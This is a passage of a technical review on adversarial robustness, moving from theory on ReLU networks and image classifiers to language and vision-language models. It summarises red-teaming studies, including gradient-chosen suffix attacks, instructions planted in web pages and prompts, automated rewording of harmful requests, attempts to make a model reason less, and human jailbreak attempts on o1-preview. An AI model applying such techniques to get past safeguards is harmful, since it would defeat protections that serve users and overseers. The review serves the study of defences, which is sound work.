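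Ordinary training can lead a ReLU network towards robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that in one simple setting, a network with two hidden neurons tends towards a robust solution under gradient flow. With the finite steps of real gradient descent, however, robustness provably improves very slowly, so a developer who stops training at a normal point may never see the benefit.

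### Attacks that must produce realistic images

The attack on the averaging network produces an image unlike any in the data, with small values in sixteen positions at once. If the attacker had to stay close to a cluster centre, the attack would fail. The data manifold is the set of images that the data source can produce, and some researchers suspect that most adversarial examples lie off it. Photographs are a poor test of this idea because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs are still realistic.

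*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids the problem by using computer-drawn curves. The task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 1,200 numbers and computes the correct label, so an attacker can change either the pixels or the numbers. Changing the numbers always gives another genuine curve. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images without repeating any.

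| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 98.75% |
| Clean images | Pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean images | Numbers behind the curve, most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Images with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.08 | Pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to genuine curves removed about 94% of the errors. The remaining errors tended to involve curves close to the true dividing line, such as loops that barely touch. The pixel attack, by contrast, also caused errors on obvious cases.

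The two budgets have different units, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of change to the numbers and reported the one that lowered accuracy most. Accuracy rose again at larger sizes, which suggests that the search missed some errors, so 94.8% is an upper estimate of accuracy.

Training on noisy images removed most of the pixel errors too. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, far more than the attack budget, so the training data surrounded each clean image with correctly labelled examples. This gets harder as images grow. At twice the resolution and the same change per pixel, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, although clean accuracy without noise training had risen to 99.59%. Ford and colleagues had found only moderate gains from noise training on photographs, where data are scarcer and labels less certain.

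Kindermans and Staats were confident that their generated data contained no accidental correlations between pixels and labels. If so, a network can be very fragile even when its data contain no non-robust features. Vulnerability would then also come from regions where the training data give no information about the right answer, as in the sixteen-cluster example. The two explanations overlap, though. Even though the data in that example allow a robust classifier, the averaging network's score meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, because it always predicts the label on clean data and reverses under a small change.

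### From two layers to large networks

The theorems on clustered data describe networks with one hidden layer, trained until the loss approaches zero. Vardi and colleagues trained to a loss below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to this limit, far below the loss at which developers normally stop. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, also lack the simple scaling property that the analysis of gradient flow requires.

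The condition on the data is stricter than it looks. Frei and colleagues require

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest inner product between centres, in absolute value, and σ is the spread within a cluster. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, perfectly perpendicular centres and a spread of only 1/√d, the theorem allows at most nine clusters. With σ = 1, which the paper uses in one of its examples, it allows none, even for a 224-by-224 colour image. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters. As proved, it describes a tendency in very high dimensions and guarantees little about images of ordinary size.

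The theorems are consistent with the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks, because their perturbation depends on the data and not on the particular network, and so should transfer too. But shared non-robust features would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and found that the architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. Transfer therefore can't show which explanation matters more in large networks.

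### Predicting how much robustness to expect

None of these results predicts the attack curve of an ordinary image classifier. The bound by Frei and colleagues contains an unspecified constant and the number of clusters, which nobody knows for photographs. A rough calculation shows that it is far from a usable estimate. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a CIFAR-10 image with the average subtracted has a length of about 14. Ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, which is 1/55 of that length. If the constant is 1, so that the ratio of budget to length is 1/√k for k perpendicular clusters, a ratio of 1/55 would require about 3,000 clusters, almost one for every dimension of the image.

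The bound is also the same for every network width, so it cannot explain why a wider ResNet-50 was more robust on ImageNet-100. Results that do not depend on how training works are incomplete too. The power law for small budgets gives the shape of the curve but not its scale, and the isoperimetric bound can only be calculated after measuring the error rate in noise.

Ilyas and colleagues come closest to predicting an amount, in a model where both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance. Ordinary training then recovers the true distributions, and an attacker who pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation raises the loss by

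the sum over all directions i of [(Csᵢ/(Csᵢ − 1))² − 1],

where sᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i. A direction with Csᵢ = 10 adds 0.23 to the loss, and one with Csᵢ = 2 adds 3. Most of the damage therefore comes from directions in which the data vary little, and for a given total variance it is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. The formula predicts loss, not accuracy, and it needs the exact covariance of data that are truly normal, which photographs are not.

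## Language models: what replaces the size of the perturbation

A single number, ε, can measure the size of an attack on an image because small changes to pixel values rarely change what the image shows. Text has no such number. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and an attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly. Even a small edit may change the correct answer. Swapping two digits turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", and deleting "not" reverses an instruction.

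A long edit to a prompt may not change the correct answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked models to decide whether two passwords matched and to ignore anything after the second one, so an attacker could add any number of tokens at the end without changing the correct answer.

The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and embeddings do have a length. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) used gradient search to find embeddings that made OpenAI's own models give wrong answers. Without a limit, these embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones, so in some tests the researchers capped them at the average length for a real token. The cap resembles ε, but it limits the embedding's length rather than its distance from the original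 text. A user who can only type cannot enter such an embedding.

### Quantities on the horizontal axis

Most testers fix which edits an attacker may make, such as adding ten tokens at the end, and vary something else.

The size of a change to text can be measured by the number of characters or words altered. If an attacker may change up to k characters, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as k grows, as it does with ε. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, on sorting news articles by topic. Its accuracy was 44.5% with one changed character, and adversarial fine-tuning of its text encoder raised this to 63.3%. With no limit on k, accuracy normally falls to zero, as it does for images with an unlimited pixel budget. This isn't evidence of a fault in the model, because the text has changed so much that its original label no longer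 fits.

If the edits are random typing errors, the result is a noise curve, which can rise in places. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), accuracy on legal questions generally fell as typing errors became more frequent, but some models did not decline steadily. On multiple-choice questions, such a curve should end near the accuracy of random guessing, not at zero.

The number of attempts can also replace the size of the perturbation. If the attacker needs only one success, the share of requests on which the model resists every attempt cannot rise as attempts increase. With a constant chance p of success per attempt, that share after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero for any p above zero. Human testers working with Zaremba and colleagues needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview, a reasoning model, break a content policy at its lowest reasoning setting, and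 22.6 at its highest. If the chance of success were constant, the model would resist 25 attempts about 9% of the time at the lowest setting and 32% at the highest. Even at the highest setting, it would resist 100 attempts only about 1% of the time. These estimates are rough because real testers learn from their failures.

Howe and colleagues used the attacker's computation, κ. They found that the share of successful attacks, ρ, roughly followed

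ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a,

where a and b depend on the model and task. If a is 0.5, an attacker who uses 100 times as much computation multiplies the odds of success by ten. A success rate of 10% would become 53%, and another factor of 100 would raise it to 92%. The formula implies that the model's accuracy eventually reaches zero, but it describes only the range they measured. There are finitely many ten-token suffixes, and if none of them fools the model on some text, more computation cannot help. As long as the tester keeps every success, the curve can only fall, and it ends at the true robust accuracy for the permitted edits. It is therefore closer to a plot of accuracy against attack steps than to one of accuracy against ε.

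For models that accept images, testers can use the ordinary pixel budget. Accuracy must fall as the budget grows, and it usually reaches zero, except on questions that the model can answer without the image, such as the colour of a ripe banana.

### Model size, with and without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion) on classification tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Their main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to append to each text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

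Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks. The attacks ran for two or ten rounds, depending on the task, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so we can't use those rates to tell which task is hardest to attack.

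Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given success rate.

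The protection also carried over to a weaker attack not used in training. When the attacker inserted the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model kept much when the tokens came at the beginning. At every model size tested, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could offset this by less than doubling their own. Larger models gave the defender a better starting position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

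Without any adversarial training of their own, Howe and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more robust on one task, refusing harmful requests. They think this is because the models they used for that task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5, had already undergone safety training. Developers usually train public assistants against some attacks before release, so an attack curve for a deployed assistant measures the combined effect of that training and the robustness the model would have had anyway, and an outsider can't separate the two.

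### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computation o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini used for reasoning before answering. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied, although both models had undergone general safety training.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally approached zero as the model reasoned more. The rate sometimes rose at first, because models that reasoned very little sometimes failed to multiply by seven as the attacker wanted.

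Longer reasoning also helped the models follow unambiguous rules and ignore instructions planted in web pages. Their robustness to a collection of known techniques for getting around safety rules also rose almost steadily.

Giving the model more time to reason made little difference when an attacking program could keep rewording a request for harmful information. The program often removed the harmful intent from the wording, and the model then gave general information that its policy may have allowed. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the automatic grader, not a loss of robustness. That is plausible for the examples they give, but if people can't agree on whether an answer breaks the rules, the test can't measure how often the model resists.

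They limit their claim for several reasons. Reasoning can help a model resist an attack only if the model can tell instructions from other text and knows a clear policy. They studied only whether reasoning helps it apply that policy. They tested a limited set of tasks and acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Although more reasoning helped on average, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every reasoning setting except the lowest. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

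*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured accuracy when 5% to 30% of the words had one wrong character. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, when each error replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key. The guessing rates are calculated with every option equally likely.

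| Share of words mistyped | BoolQ (yes or no) | PIQA (two options) | HellaSwag (four options) | GSM8K (arithmetic, open answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 70.6% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| 30% | 54.9% | 49.4% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | about 0% |

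At 30%, the model does little better than guessing on the two tests with two possible answers. Arithmetic accuracy falls the most, partly because it starts further above chance.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found instead that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error and then fell steeply, with losses of 30 to 40 points on GSM8K when every word was mistyped. The results probably differ partly because Hu and colleagues left numbers unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues sometimes altered them, which can change the correct answer. When Zhu and colleagues swapped adjacent characters, 77% of previously correct GSM8K answers became wrong if a swap affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct solutions to the altered problem. But the models also had trouble with misspelt words,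 since a third of previously correct answers became wrong even when every number was intact.

The share of characters or words altered is also a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters, accuracy fell by 23.8 points if they replaced letters but by only 2.4 points if they swapped or doubled them. Accuracy depended more closely on how many of the original tokens remained. A misspelling can split a familiar word into tokens that the model has rarely seen.

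Realistic typing errors reduce accuracy less than arbitrary ones. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated the mistakes people make on real keyboards and left numbers unchanged. At a typo rate of 70%, a small Gemma 3 model solved 38.8% of arithmetic problems with realistic errors and 12.0% with errors that ignored the keyboard layout. The researchers suggest that the model had already met similar mistakes in its training text. Tolerance learned this way is incidental robustness, because nobody chose the mistakes to make the model fail.

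Across the 18 open models in that study, larger ones usually tolerated typing errors slightly better. At a rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the Qwen models showed no consistent trend with size. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text without making them more tolerant of errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more robust to typing errors. In Hu and colleagues' test on 164 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B lost 6.8 points to neighbouring-key errors with its reasoning mode off and 1.8 with it on. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 10% of words mistyped, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. Altered numbers can't be the main cause of the larger loss, because the largest losses with reasoning were on HellaSwag and BoolQ, which don't test arithmetic.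 Zhu and colleagues used only 400 questions in all, so chance could account for much of the difference.

When Hu and colleagues ran the same questions twice without typing errors, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong because of small differences in the computation. These changes largely cancel out in average accuracy, but a tester who counted every changed answer as damage would overstate the effect of typing errors.

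### Images shown to language models

Many models that accept pictures use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into features for the language model. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model, uses CLIP's encoder, which was not adversarially trained. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.0% on two sets of questions about pictures. Under the same attacks, a version whose encoder had been adversarially fine-tuned at 2/255 scored 23.0% and 9.1%. A third version, whose encoder and complete model were both adversarially trained at 8/255, scored 61.0% and 32.4%.

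*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also found that LLaVA with the original encoder failed almost completely at 8/255. These budgets are too large to measure the model's incidental robustness, as they are for ordinary image classifiers.

McDonald and colleagues also used 200 images that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a different set of networks. They asked each model to choose the right label from a list, with and without written reasoning. The list had 30 labels for the LLaVA models and 1,000 for the two larger models.

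| Model | Clean | Attacked | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 38.0% | 82.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA, adversarially fine-tuned encoder | 61.5% | 56.0% | 71.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA, adversarial training throughout | 62.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 27.0% | 68.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 67.5% | 18.0% |

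LLaVA-v1.5 kept 38.0% accuracy here, although attacks at a quarter of this budget had reduced its accuracy to zero. Those attacks used the model's own gradients, while the images here were made to attack other networks, so 38.0% is a very loose upper estimate of its robust accuracy at 16/255.

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps against altered images mainly when the model already has some robustness. The LLaVA results are weak evidence for this, because the three models gained 6.5, 9.5 and 11.0 points under attack, and 200 images are too few to distinguish these gains reliably. Two other results are stronger evidence. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, gained much from longer reasoning only after its encoder was adversarially fine-tuned. When Zaremba and colleagues showed the same altered images to a version of o1, its error rate was 46%, and the most reasoning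 they tried lowered it only to 39%.
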